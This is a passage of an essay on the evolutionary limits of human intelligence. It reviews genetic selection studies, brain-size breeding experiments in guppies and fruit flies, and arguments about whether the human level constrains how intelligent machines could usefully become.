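Humphrey argues that anyone who finds an adequate substitute for a lost ability will probably come out ahead, because most strategies at least as good as the ability will be better than it. His argument leaves out the people who never find a substitute. A mutation spreads only if the gains of those who succeed outweigh the losses of those who fail, and he estimates neither. He also finds it puzzling that half of all people score below 100 on IQ tests, but about half always will, because 100 is the average by definition.

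If Humphrey is right about cooperation, extra intelligence was a social disadvantage, but only for people who were cleverer than their neighbours. If a whole band had become cleverer, its members might still have needed one another to solve harder problems. Humphrey also quotes Darwin's view that, as far as advantage is concerned, there is "no definite limit to the continued development of the brain" in humans.

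The essay also describes a more conventional explanation. Harmful mutations keep arising, and those that affect the brain only slightly can persist for many generations before selection removes them. The average person might then be less intelligent than the best human design allows. Mutations, rather than high resource demands or a low benefit, would explain that part of the shortfall. Humphrey accepts that mutations play some part but doubts that they are the whole explanation.

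### Has selection changed intelligence recently?

If human intelligence had reached a stable optimum, selection should now be holding it roughly constant. Geneticists have used *polygenic scores* to look for changes. They compare the DNA of many people to find variants linked to a trait, such as years of schooling. A person's score is the sum of the variants they carry, weighted by how strongly each is linked to the trait.

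Each genetic variant has a tiny effect. According to *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, the first large genetic study of schooling, in 2013, compared about 125,000 people and found only three variants, each of which explained about 0.02% of the differences in their schooling. Later studies of up to 3 million people found thousands of variants.

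In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026), Akbari, Perry and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. Migration alone can make a variant more common, so they tested whether when people lived predicted their variants better than their relatedness to everyone else did. The average genetic score for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago.

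A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in a genetic score corresponds to a much smaller rise in intelligence. If the score explains 4% of the differences in intelligence between people, its correlation with intelligence is 0.2, and the rise would predict a gain of about 0.15 standard deviations, or two IQ points. The score misses many relevant variants, so the full genetic change could have been larger.

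The main risk in such work is population stratification, which *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* explains as a combination of genetic and environmental differences between groups. If a variant is common in a region with good schools, it will appear to help people at school even if it does nothing. When Akbari and colleagues examined height, they found overwhelming evidence of change over time, but it disappeared once they corrected for ancestry.

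The results for schooling held up better. They remained when Akbari and colleagues used effects measured in East Asians, whose ancestry differs in unrelated ways, and were weaker but still present with effects measured within families. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, a smaller analysis of 3,244 ancient people, also found a rise in a score for general cognition, though not in the part of the score from DNA regions linked to language. By contrast, *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* reports no overall selection on variants linked to dyslexia over the past 15,000 years.

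It is less clear what selection favoured. There are no intelligence test results from the Bronze Age, and the variants that raise the schooling score overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of traits linked to diabetes. Selection on metabolism could therefore have raised the schooling score as a side effect. Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on brain volume. The evidence is also mostly European. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) notes that earlier work of this kind largely left out other regions.

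The direction of selection reversed in the twentieth century, at least in some countries. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) studied 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990 and estimated that their average genetic score for educational attainment fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and those who had children had their first about seven months later. The pattern in men was similar but weaker.

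Eighty years at this rate would lower the score by only 0.08 standard deviations. But the decline is about 16 times as fast as the ancient rise in the schooling score, although the two scores are not identical. People with high scores live longer, so they were overrepresented among the older people in the sample, which made the decline look steeper than it was. To check for this effect, Kong and colleagues looked separately at people born from 1940 onwards.

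Small families among educated people do not fully explain the decline. Among Icelandic women who had only the compulsory ten years of schooling, those with higher scores still had fewer children. Men with more schooling had slightly more children than other men with the same score. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that schooling and family size were linked in opposite directions in Estonian men and women, as in several Nordic studies.

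*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) found selection against genetic scores for schooling and earnings among 409,629 British people, most strongly in poorer groups. Its explanation is that higher earnings make children easier to afford, but also mean giving up more pay for every hour spent on childcare. If the second effect is stronger, people with well-paid skills will have fewer children. The sample was healthier and better educated than the country as a whole, and correcting for this made the estimated effects 48% larger on average.

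These scores partly measure family background. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* reports that in 1,095 families, the link between children's genetic scores for schooling and their school results at 16 shrank by 34% after the researchers allowed for the parents' scores. Parents with high scores may, for example, provide more books or tend to marry each other. The variants still become rarer if the people who carry them have fewer children, but the effect on children's abilities will be smaller than the raw scores suggest.

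Kari Stefansson, who worked on the Icelandic study, says in Progress Educational Trust's *education genes linked to lower fertility are declining* that better and more widely available schooling would presumably keep raising the general level of education. The review *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* calls the data on selection for schooling and income conflicting.

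### Cost or benefit?

The brain's heavy demands are good evidence that greater intelligence had serious drawbacks, but they don't by themselves establish that it would have been useful. If the brain was at its optimum size, the last bit of such demanding tissue must have brought our ancestors a substantial benefit. The benefit could still have levelled off just beyond that size, as in one of the two formulas for the size of a trait given earlier.

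The growth of the human brain is a better test. As human ancestors found richer food and had more energy available, their brains roughly tripled in size. We would expect this if the difficulty of supporting a larger brain had limited intelligence, although harder problems may have made intelligence more useful at the same time. If selection was acting on mental ability at all, the ancient DNA also suggests that greater ability still helped people only a few thousand years ago.

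Modern data show how a trait's drawbacks can limit it even when more of it would bring large benefits. In Iceland, people with higher genetic scores for schooling tend to live longer and stay in education longer, but they start families later and have fewer children. Selection therefore works against the variants behind those scores, although most people would welcome the longer life and better education that go with them.

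## Do more intelligent animals and species do better?

Modern Icelanders are a poor guide to how selection usually acts on intelligence, because contraception and careers affect how many children they have. Researchers can run simpler tests on other animals by breeding them for larger brains or better learning and seeing what else changes. These experiments give better evidence of cause and effect than comparing wild species does.

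### Guppies bred for larger brains

In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred guppies, which are small tropical fish, for brains that were large or small for their bodies. They could weigh a guppy's brain only by dissecting the fish, so they let each pair breed before killing them. They started with 75 pairs and kept the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their size and, separately, the offspring of the 15 with the smallest. They repeated the selection in the next generation, and ran the whole experiment three times with different fish. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed by about 9%, while their bodies were the same size.

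The researchers then trained the fish to associate either two or four symbols with food. When they took the food away, large-brained females were better than small-brained ones at swimming to the right number of symbols. Brain size made no clear difference in males. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe challenged the claim that larger brains had improved learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*.

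Males may have cared less about food. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) gave 36 males a different reward, a female at the end of a maze. The large-brained and small-brained groups now differed in brain size by 13.8%. Each male swam the maze once a day for two weeks. The groups took about equally long on the first day, but over the last three days the large-brained males averaged 47 seconds and the small-brained males 86. The groups were equally quick to leave the starting area, and earlier tests had found no difference in swimming speed, so motivation and fitness probably don't explain the result. The evidence that large-brained males learned faster is weaker than the final times suggest, because the difference in learning fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers left out the first day.

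Larger brains did not help with every task. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, female fish had to choose between two colours, and the researchers switched the correct colour ten times. A fish that notices the pattern can change its choice after a single mistake. Large-brained females were no more likely to adopt an efficient strategy than small-brained ones, although they had more neurons.

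The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and about 15% fewer offspring. Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, found that large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. They were no keener to eat than small-brained females and digested their food no more efficiently, so neither appetite nor digestion made up for the smaller gut.

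*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the benefits of a larger brain could outweigh its drawbacks. The researchers put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams, divided equally among large- and small-brained males and females. After six weeks they added a pike cichlid, a fish that eats guppies, to each stream. Thirteen weeks later, 50.2% of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 43.6% of the small-brained females. Among males the figures were 38.3% and 40.0%, which is not a meaningful difference. The researchers suggest that predators spotted large-brained males more easily because they are more colourful.

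A large-brained female was therefore about 15% more likely to survive the cichlid but had about 15% fewer offspring. Multiplying 1.15 by 0.85 gives 0.98, so on this very rough measure the two effects almost cancel out. Large-brained females would do better with more predators, as Kotrschal and colleagues also expect, and worse with none. The fish had almost unlimited food, so the trial left out much of the difficulty of feeding a large brain, but also any advantage a large brain gives in finding food.

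It isn't certain how the large-brained females avoided the cichlid. Guppies often take the risk of swimming up to a predator to inspect it, and *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* found that large-brained females spent less time doing so. But a later experiment, *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, found no clear overall effect of predators on brain size relative to body size. Compared with females that had faced no predator, large survivors had larger brains for their body size and small survivors had smaller ones.

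The breeding programme also had no unselected lines, so we can't tell how much of each difference arose because large-brained guppies did better than ordinary ones and how much because small-brained guppies did worse. The experiments show that brain size affects learning, survival and breeding, but they are weaker evidence that a guppy would benefit from a larger brain than usual. Leslie Aiello, who co-proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, told National Geographic in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the results to other species and would like to see similar work on mammals such as mice.

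### Fruit flies bred for learning

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for learning and compared them with unselected lines. They offered the flies orange and pineapple jellies, one of which contained bitter quinine. Later they offered both jellies without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the one that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered which jelly had been bitter left more offspring. Within about 20 generations, the selected flies learned clearly better than the unselected ones.

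In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that this improvement had a drawback. When food was scarce, larvae from the selected lines competed less successfully against another strain than larvae from the unselected lines did, even though the flies had been selected only for what they learned as adults. In 2008 Kawecki and other colleagues found that flies bred for learning had lives about 15% shorter than those of unselected flies. Flies that researchers had bred for long life were almost 40% worse at learning when young.

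So fruit flies can evolve to learn better than ordinary fruit flies do. Natural selection could have improved their learning quickly but hadn't, as we would expect if the drawbacks of better learning had limited it. Another possibility is that better learning may help wild flies very little, since the laboratory experiments selected for it unusually strongly.

Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, give a reason why faster learning can be harmful even if it takes no extra energy. In their example, an animal's memory of an object grows by 1 unit each time it sees the object. The memory fades by 0.1 units a minute unless it reaches 4 units, when it becomes permanent. An animal that sees the object every five minutes will remember it permanently after about half an hour, but one that sees it once an hour never will.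 If the threshold were 1 instead of 4, the animal would learn after seeing the object once, but it would also permanently remember every coincidence.

The best learning speed, like the best length of time to concentrate, therefore depends on the task. Lotem and Halpern mention an experiment in which researchers varied how reliable different cues were for 40 generations of fruit flies, and the flies evolved greater sensitivity to the reliable ones. They also expect extra neurons to help an animal only if it has a use for the memory or connections they provide. This is an argument that intelligence is limited by how much it benefits the animal, although the limit would rise if the animal's way of life gave it more to learn.

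### Clever individuals

Breeding experiments can show what a larger brain or better learning does, but not whether selection favours it in everyday life. To find out, researchers test individual animals of one species and then record how long they live or how many young they raise.

Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, reviewed 45 studies of this kind, most of them on birds. The studies reported 211 relationships between a test of mental ability, such as learning speed, and a measure of fitness, such as survival. Animals that did better on the test had higher fitness in 48 of these and lower fitness in 14. The other 149 were not statistically significant.

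If mental ability never affected fitness, about 11 of the 211 relationships would still have passed the usual test of significance by chance, with five or six in each direction. There were many more positive results than that. But researchers and journals often leave unsuccessful tests unpublished, and Madden and colleagues found that larger samples were less likely to produce a significant result. We would expect the opposite if the effects were real and everyone published everything. Of the 62 significant results, 43 were restricted in some way, such as to one sex. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance, so some may have kept dividing up their data until they found a significant result.

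The results varied with the ability tested and the measure of fitness. Broad abilities, such as problem solving, were more often related to fitness than specific ones, such as learning to distinguish two shapes. After adjusting for other differences between the tests, Madden and colleagues estimated the chance of a significant result at 43% when a study measured survival and 9% when it measured breeding, with wide margins of error. Breeding is closer to what selection acts on, but none of the studies counted an animal's lifetime offspring. Most of the animals breed in several years, so success in one season may be a poor measure of the total.

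Madden and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a consistent link is weak. Even if better studies also found only weak evidence, that wouldn't show that intelligence is useless to the animals. If selection has brought an ability to its optimum, animals with slightly more or less of it should do almost equally well. In the earlier model, where the benefit is logarithmic and each unit of the trait reduces fitness by 1, animals with 10% more or less than the optimum lose only about 0.4% of their net fitness. A study of a few dozen birds could not detect that difference. More of the trait would still bring benefits in that model, but beyond the optimum its drawbacks outweigh them. A weak link between ability and fitness is compatible with a trait being limited by such drawbacks or by a lack of further benefit.

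### Larger-brained species

Comparisons between species seem at first to contradict each other. In 2007 Daniel Sol and colleagues found that adult birds of species with large brains for their size die at lower rates in the wild. They explain this with the *cognitive buffer hypothesis*, the idea that a large brain helps an animal invent responses to unfamiliar dangers. Kotrschal and colleagues' paper on predators lists several findings that fit this idea. Large-brained birds are better at colonising cities. Large-brained birds, mammals and reptiles are also more likely to establish themselves where people have introduced them, but this is not true of large-brained fish.

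But in 2016 Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) reports that they attributed the extra risk to slower reproduction. Large-brained mammals have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters.

Both findings can be true, even of the same animals, because a long life does not guarantee a growing population. Imagine two species, and suppose that hunters start killing an extra 10% of the adults of each one every year:

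| | Small-brained species | Large-brained species |
|---|---|---|
| Adults that survive a year without hunting | 50% | 90% |
| New adults per existing adult each year, at most | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Fastest growth without hunting | 50% a year | 5% a year |
| Adults that survive a year with hunting | 40% | 80% |
| Fastest growth with hunting | 40% a year | −5% a year |
| Average remaining life of an adult with hunting | 1.7 years | 5 years |

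Adults of the large-brained species still live about three times as long as adults of the small-brained species. But the large-brained population halves roughly every 14 years, while the small-brained species can easily replace its losses.

Sol and colleagues studied birds and Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues studied mammals, so differences between the two groups may also play a part. The extinction risks are present-day ones, mostly caused by people hunting animals or destroying their habitats. Slow breeding is especially dangerous under such pressure. It was probably less dangerous over the millions of years when these mammals evolved large brains, since otherwise many would already have disappeared.

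### Klotz's argument from survival

Klotz goes further and doubts that general intelligence is a good survival strategy at all. Most people judge its success by technology or control over nature. He considers this circular, because those are the things intelligent animals happen to be good at. He proposes judging it instead by how long a lineage lasts, a measure that applies equally to bacteria and people.

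By that measure, humans have achieved little so far. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long, and photosynthetic cyanobacteria for about 3 billion. Neither has anything like general intelligence. Klotz concludes that a lineage can last a very long time without it, and that a large brain may waste energy in stable surroundings.

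Klotz then considers the mass extinction of 66 million years ago, which began with an asteroid impact and eliminated about 76% of species, including all dinosaurs except birds. The survivors tended to be small animals that ate a varied diet and lived in burrows or water. Mammals were among them, but their brains were still modest and grew larger only afterwards. Klotz finds much the same pattern in the more severe extinction of 252 million years ago, and notes that palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped animals survive.

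Finally, he argues that intelligence creates its own dangers. People took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. They may also be able to engineer a lethal pandemic. He thinks this danger is inherent in general intelligence, because any ability to change the world includes the ability to change it disastrously. He says no other survival strategy threatens the species that uses it. He suggests that this danger might also explain the lack of any sign of intelligent life elsewhere, though he calls this speculative.

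Klotz calls the long-term value of intelligence an open question and does not claim to have proved that intelligence is harmful. He thinks this uncertainty is a reason for caution about artificial general intelligence, even if it is well aligned with human wishes.

The horseshoe crab comparison compares a single species with a whole lineage. The horseshoe crabs of 450 million years ago belonged to different species from the four alive today. A typical mammal species lasts perhaps a million years, so *Homo sapiens*, at 300,000 years, is not especially young or old. If we compare lineages instead, humans belong to the mammals, which are more than 200 million years old, and to the same tree of life as cyanobacteria. Human ancestors survived every mass extinction that the ancestors of horseshoe crabs did. Our species' current age is also a poor guide to how long it will last.

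Looking only at living lineages makes simple animals seem more durable than they are. Trilobites, like their distant relatives the horseshoe crabs, had no general intelligence, and they died out about 250 million years ago, as did many other simple animals. Klotz acknowledges this bias. He replies that some lineages without intelligence have lasted extraordinarily long and no intelligent one has yet done so, though there has been only one intelligent lineage.

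We can learn little about human-level intelligence from mass extinctions, because no animal had it during any of the five largest. Brain size is missing from the lists of helpful traits partly because it is hard to measure in fossils and few researchers have tested it. In the studies Klotz cites, a wide geographic range most consistently helped groups of species survive, and a varied diet often helped too. People live on every continent and eat almost anything, largely because they are intelligent. They are larger than most of the survivors and need more food, but they can store it.

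Klotz accepts that intelligence might let a species prevent a catastrophe, and calls this the best objection to his view. He replies that no species has yet shown it can prevent its own extinction. In 2022, however, NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. This was far short of deflecting an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, but less intelligent species, such as horseshoe crabs, could not have done it.

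His claim that only intelligent species endanger themselves is also too strong. Cyanobacteria, one of his own examples, filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life around them, and some geologists think this set off an ice age in which ice covered most of the planet. Animals can also ruin their surroundings on a smaller scale. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen they depended on in winter. After a severe winter, only 42 were left.

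Even so, the danger people pose to themselves is the strongest part of Klotz's case. To last as long as a typical mammal species, humanity would have to keep its average risk of extinction to about one in a million per year. At a constant risk of one in ten thousand per year, it would last only about 10,000 years on average. We don't know whether people will learn to reduce such risks faster than they create new ones, and one species that is still alive can't show whether intelligence helps species last.

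None of this would explain why human intelligence stopped growing, because selection doesn't maximise how long a lineage lasts. A gene spreads if its bearers leave more offspring than their neighbours, even if it makes the species more likely to die out a million years later. Klotz himself distinguishes what helps an individual from what helps its species to persist. His argument also fits badly with the idea that intelligence beyond some level is useless, since he worries that it brings too much power, such as the ability to make nuclear weapons.

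### Does high intelligence limit itself?

In *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, Arold (2021) asks why only one lineage has developed human-like intelligence, which he defines as the kind that makes advanced technological societies possible. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. If human-like intelligence is so useful, it should have evolved repeatedly too, unless it is unusually hard to produce.

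Arold doubts that it is. The human brain is roughly a scaled-up primate brain. It grew larger mainly because its rapid growth before birth continued into infancy. In mice, changing the activity of a single gene produces more of the cells that develop into neurons, in a pattern like that of primates. A large brain needs a lot of energy, but so does flight, and a cleverer animal can find better food. Elephants, dolphins, apes and some birds already have complex social lives, and many animals use tools.

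Arold therefore suggests that natural selection usually works against human-like intelligence because of the harm that comes with it. One example is the capuchin, a clever monkey of Central and South America that uses tools to get at food most animals can't reach. Capuchins spend much of their time harassing one another and playing odd games, such as poking one another's eyeballs, and in the population he describes, fights with other capuchins are the main cause of death. If becoming cleverer also made them more aggressive, they might lose more than they gained. He also points to mental illness, including a proposal that schizophrenia is a consequence of humans having language.

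He speculates that humans may have escaped this trap because their brains grew quickly, as a side effect of other changes, and because early humans were scarce. With only about ten people per 100 square kilometres, they had fewer rivals to fight. He thinks the harmful effects have become more serious now that people are numerous and are using up the resources they depend on.

Arold offers these ideas as speculation, and the evidence for them is thin. He calls the capuchin example anecdotal, and it doesn't show that cleverer capuchins are more violent or leave fewer young. The link with schizophrenia may hold between species, but within human populations, people with higher intelligence test scores are less likely to develop it. He also concedes that nobody can estimate how likely grasping hands, social learning, a rich diet and a flexible system of communication are to occur together in one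 animal. If that combination is rare, human-like intelligence could have evolved only once even if it was never harmful. The first species to evolve it may also have made it harder for others to do so, by spreading across the world and taking over their habitats.

His best example of intelligence limiting itself comes from islands in Thailand, where long-tailed macaques use stones to open shellfish. They are so good at it that they have severely depleted the shellfish. The remaining ones are smaller, so the monkeys now use smaller stones. The researchers who studied them expect that the tools may eventually stop being worth using, and that the macaques will then lose the skill. More skill with stones would only exhaust the shellfish sooner, but a monkey clever enough to find another source of food would still benefit.

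## Does the evolved level limit a mind that did not evolve?

Guppies, fruit flies and people need food both to build their brains and to reproduce, so using more for one leaves less for the other. A computer runs on electricity and has no young to raise, so it doesn't face this trade-off. The more the limits on human intelligence come from thinking itself, rather than from bodies and reproduction, the better a guide the human level is to what a machine could usefully reach.

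### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg devised their challenge for drugs, genetic changes and other ways of enhancing people. They define an enhancement as a change that improves some part of a person beyond its normal healthy state or adds a new ability, such as sensing magnetic fields. It need not be desirable, since few people would want to sweat more. For any enhancement that looks beneficial, they ask why people have not already evolved it. They compare evolution to a great engineer and look for places where the comparison fails, because even a much worse engineer might do better there.

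If we find a good reason why selection would not have produced a trait that would benefit us, the challenge gives us no special reason to expect failure. If the most likely reason is that the trait does harm, we should expect the enhancement to backfire. If we can't think of any reason, they recommend great caution, although good trial results can outweigh it.

In the 2021 revision, Bostrom and colleagues answer critics who thought the challenge assumed that evolution produces optimal designs. They reply that the challenge is a way to look for where evolution falls short, and that anyone who overrates evolution will only be too cautious. They add in a footnote that assuming we can beat evolution "at its own game" will become more reasonable as technology advances.

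Designers who build a machine from scratch have no delicate body to disrupt, as they would if they were enhancing a person. But we can still ask why no animal has evolved much greater intelligence if it is so useful. The same three kinds of answer are possible.

### New resources and new demands

A trade-off can change because people have resources their ancestors lacked. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section, and a long childhood is much less dangerous than it was. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore think that a treatment that slightly increased brain growth in the womb, or prolonged it in infancy, could meet the challenge. Its drawbacks would have outweighed its benefits for a forager, but they might not now. They are less confident about drugs that reduce the need for sleep. Sleep does more than save energy, and scientists don't fully understand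 what else it does, so plentiful food isn't enough to show that people could safely sleep less.

A trade-off can also change when people face new demands. A hunter-gatherer had to notice a predator at the edge of vision and rarely had to count beyond ten, while an office worker may spend all day looking at a spreadsheet. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a greater capacity for abstract symbols might now be worth having even if it took brain tissue away from smell or finding landmarks.

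A machine changes the energy trade-off much more than a caesarean or a supermarket does. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which our ancestors had to get from food. A one-gigawatt power station produces as much power as 50 million brains use. A machine that needed 1,000 times as much power as a brain to do the same thinking would use 20 kilowatts, and the station could run 50,000 of them. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each would cost about $17,500 a year, less than most full-time salaries in rich countries.

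Running 50,000 minds at the human level is not the same as running one mind 50,000 times as intelligent, and each increase in power may add less ability than the last. Abundant power also helps only if human intelligence was limited by the energy it required. If extra thinking would have had no use, more power would not make it useful, though new demands might.

### What evolution could not build

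Living cells build with proteins, in water, using weak chemical forces. Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that evolution could not have given us diamond teeth, a titanium skeleton or fast silicon chips, however much these would have helped. They add that the effect must also be one that evolution could not have produced another way. Evolution couldn't make chips, but it could add neurons, so if a chip did only what another gram of brain would do, we would still have to explain why people don't have the extra gram. A chip meets this challenge if it can do things that neurons can't, such as sending signals at a large fraction of the speed of light or copying everything it has learned to another chip.

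Evolution can also get stuck. People might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection may be unable to remove it gradually. An engineer can start from the goal, work backwards and make all the necessary changes at once. Human brains may be stuck in similar ways, but the original chapter's main example involving intelligence is a weakly supported hypothesis about inherited diseases among Ashkenazi Jews, and the revision leaves that example out.

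Finally, evolution can be slow, so small improvements to the brain could still be spreading. In the chapter's example, a mutation starts in one in 10,000 copies of a gene. If it raises fitness by 10%, it reaches half the population in 92 generations, or about 2,300 years. If it raises fitness by 0.1%, it takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years. The chapter calls the mutation recessive, but the figures fit one that helps anyone with a single copy. A recessive mutation would take far longer.

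Bostrom and Sandberg doubt that the slowness of evolution fully explains brain size. The brain's rapid growth in human ancestors suggests that fairly simple genetic mechanisms control its size, yet selection for heavier brains was very weak in any one generation. They infer that trade-offs weakened selection. That is plausible, but selection would also have been weak if a slightly larger brain had brought little benefit.

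### What people want and selection did not favour

Even a mind that was perfect for leaving descendants might be poor for other purposes. Bostrom and Sandberg call this difference *value discordance* and apply it to mathematical ability. Suppose someone wants to be better at mathematics, and neither new conditions nor the limits of evolution explain why people aren't better at it already. We should then expect greater ability to reduce fitness in some way, and we need a plausible idea of how. Many people would accept studying for longer and having fewer children, but an unknown effect could be a serious illness.

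They suggest that the negative correlation between IQ and fertility in many modern societies might be an example of value discordance. The Icelandic results on genetic scores for schooling, described earlier, fit this suggestion well.

Selection can also fail to favour traits that benefit the group. Suppose a clever forager invents a trap that adds 1 unit of fitness for each of the 30 people in his band, including himself, but his larger brain reduces his own fitness by 3. The band as a whole gains 27 units, but he loses 2. Unless the others are close relatives, selection will work against brains like his. By contrast, a company that builds a machine to design traps can sell the traps to all 30 people.

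A machine has no biological fitness, so its builders can judge it entirely by what they want from it. This makes value discordance the most important of the three answers for machines. It can apply even if human intelligence was limited by benefit, because intelligence that would not have helped anyone raise more children might still help forecast storms. But it still depends on people having enough problems of that kind.

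### How recently civilization began

Bostrom's remark that humans are probably the stupidest species able to start a technological civilization rests on an argument about timing. Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?* (2018) uses a similar argument to conclude that people have roughly the minimum intelligence needed for one. It took about 50 million years for brains like a rat's to evolve into brains like a chimpanzee's. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only about 7 million years ago, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago.

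If intelligence rises slowly and civilization starts soon after it passes some threshold, the species that starts it will be only just above the threshold. The brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in 2.5 million years. At that rate, they would have grown by only about half a percent in the 12,000 years since farming began. Similarly, the first powered aeroplane stayed in the air for 12 seconds on its first flight, which was a poor guide to how well aeroplanes could fly.

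The weak point is the assumption that civilization started soon after people became clever enough. Farming began independently in at least ten regions within a few thousand years, including Mexico, New Guinea and the Near East. It is very unlikely that people in all these places had just become intelligent enough at the same time. They probably inherited the ability from common ancestors, who lived at least 50,000 years ago, and started farming when the last ice age ended and the climate became steadier. By then they also had tens of thousands of years of accumulated knowledge about plants, as we would expect from Henrich's account of cultural learning.

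In a thought experiment from Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), a Cro-Magnon baby brought up in an ordinary American home would probably go to college and might get a job at an investment bank. The article raises the question of why, if a high IQ is such a great advantage, its biological basis has hardly improved in 100,000 years. The ancient DNA results suggest some change, but probably not enough to answer the question.

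The cultural explanation weakens the argument from timing without refuting it. If people reached the threshold 50,000 years ago, the same rate of growth would put them about 2% above it. If they reached it 300,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* appeared, they would be 14% above it. These margins are small compared with a tripling, although brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence. But brains may have stopped growing long before farming began. In that case, people could have been well above the threshold long before they had the knowledge and climate for farming, and the date of the first farms would tell us little about how far above it they were.

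If people were far above the minimum, there must be another reason they did not take up farming in the previous warm period, which ended about 115,000 years ago. Perhaps there were too few of them, or they did not yet know enough. So it is plausible that humans are near the minimum, but the timing doesn't establish this, and it gives no support to the idea that they are near a maximum.

Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues estimate in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that abilities such as conceptual thinking and calculation are less than 100,000 years old. Evolution had to build them out of much older machinery for controlling the body and recognising patterns. In that machinery, for example, neighbouring nerve cells damp one another's activity. This exaggerates differences, which helps an animal see edges but can distort judgements that require weighing evidence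 exactly.

The newer abilities are correspondingly weak. Korteling and colleagues put the capacity of working memory at about 10 to 50 bits a second. At 50 bits a second, a person would need about 44 hours to take in one megabyte. Tying a shoelace involves millions of signals from the eyes, muscles and tendons, yet people can do it while thinking about something else. The date of 100,000 years is doubtful, since hunters probably reasoned about causes long before that. But the contrast is a good reason to expect the human level to be easier to beat in arithmetic than in tying shoelaces.

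They also say that no physical law prevents a machine from being much more intelligent than a human brain. This is true as far as anyone knows, but we can't infer from it whether building such a machine would be worth the trouble.

### Costs that belong to thinking

Someone who believes in a natural scale can accept all of this and still make a strong case. Any mind, even one without a body, has to spend time and energy, search among possibilities and ignore what does not matter.

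Search is the clearest example. A chess player typically has about 30 legal moves, and the opponent then has about 30 replies. A machine that examines every possibility must therefore do about 30 times as much work to look one move further ahead. Making it a million times as fast lets it look only about four moves further, counting each player's moves separately. Better methods can rule out many lines of play without examining them. In the best case, the standard method would let the faster machine look about eight moves further, which is still a modest gain from a millionfold increase in speed.

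Memory has a similar drawback. A mind with ten times as many facts has about a hundred times as many pairs of facts that might be relevant to each other. Good organisation can avoid much of the searching, since finding a name in a sorted list of a million takes only about 20 comparisons. But nobody knows how to sort every fact in advance for every possible question.

Thinking also takes time, during which an opportunity may pass. Suppose n steps of reasoning make a decision worth 100(1 − e^(−n)), and each second of delay reduces that value by 10. A mind that takes one step a second should stop after 2.3 seconds, for a net value of 67. A mind that takes 1,000 steps a second should stop after 9.2 steps, or about 0.009 seconds, for a net value of 99.9. The faster mind does better, but it too should stop thinking and act at some point.

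Some costs disappear in a machine, and others are merely smaller:

| Cost | In a human brain | In a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | The head has to fit through the pelvis | None |
| Learning | Each child starts again | One machine learns, and others copy the result |
| Energy | Food that one body has to find | Electricity that the owner has to buy |
| Signal delay | 15 milliseconds to cross 15 cm | 15 milliseconds to cross about 3,000 km of optical fibre |
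| Search | Grows steeply with each step ahead | Grows just as steeply |
| Delay in acting | Opportunities pass while a person thinks | Opportunities pass, but the machine may think faster |

A designed mind would therefore also have an optimal level of intelligence, which would depend on its job. A thermostat maker uses a tiny chip, although a much more capable one would add only a few dollars to the price. A national weather service buys one of the fastest computers it can afford. The thermostat's optimum is far below human intelligence, so believers in natural scales are right that more intelligence is not always better. But nothing about search, energy or delay suggests that more intelligence would stop being worthwhile for a machine at the human level, which reflects the burdens intelligence placed on a forager's body.

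### Was intelligence a poor investment?

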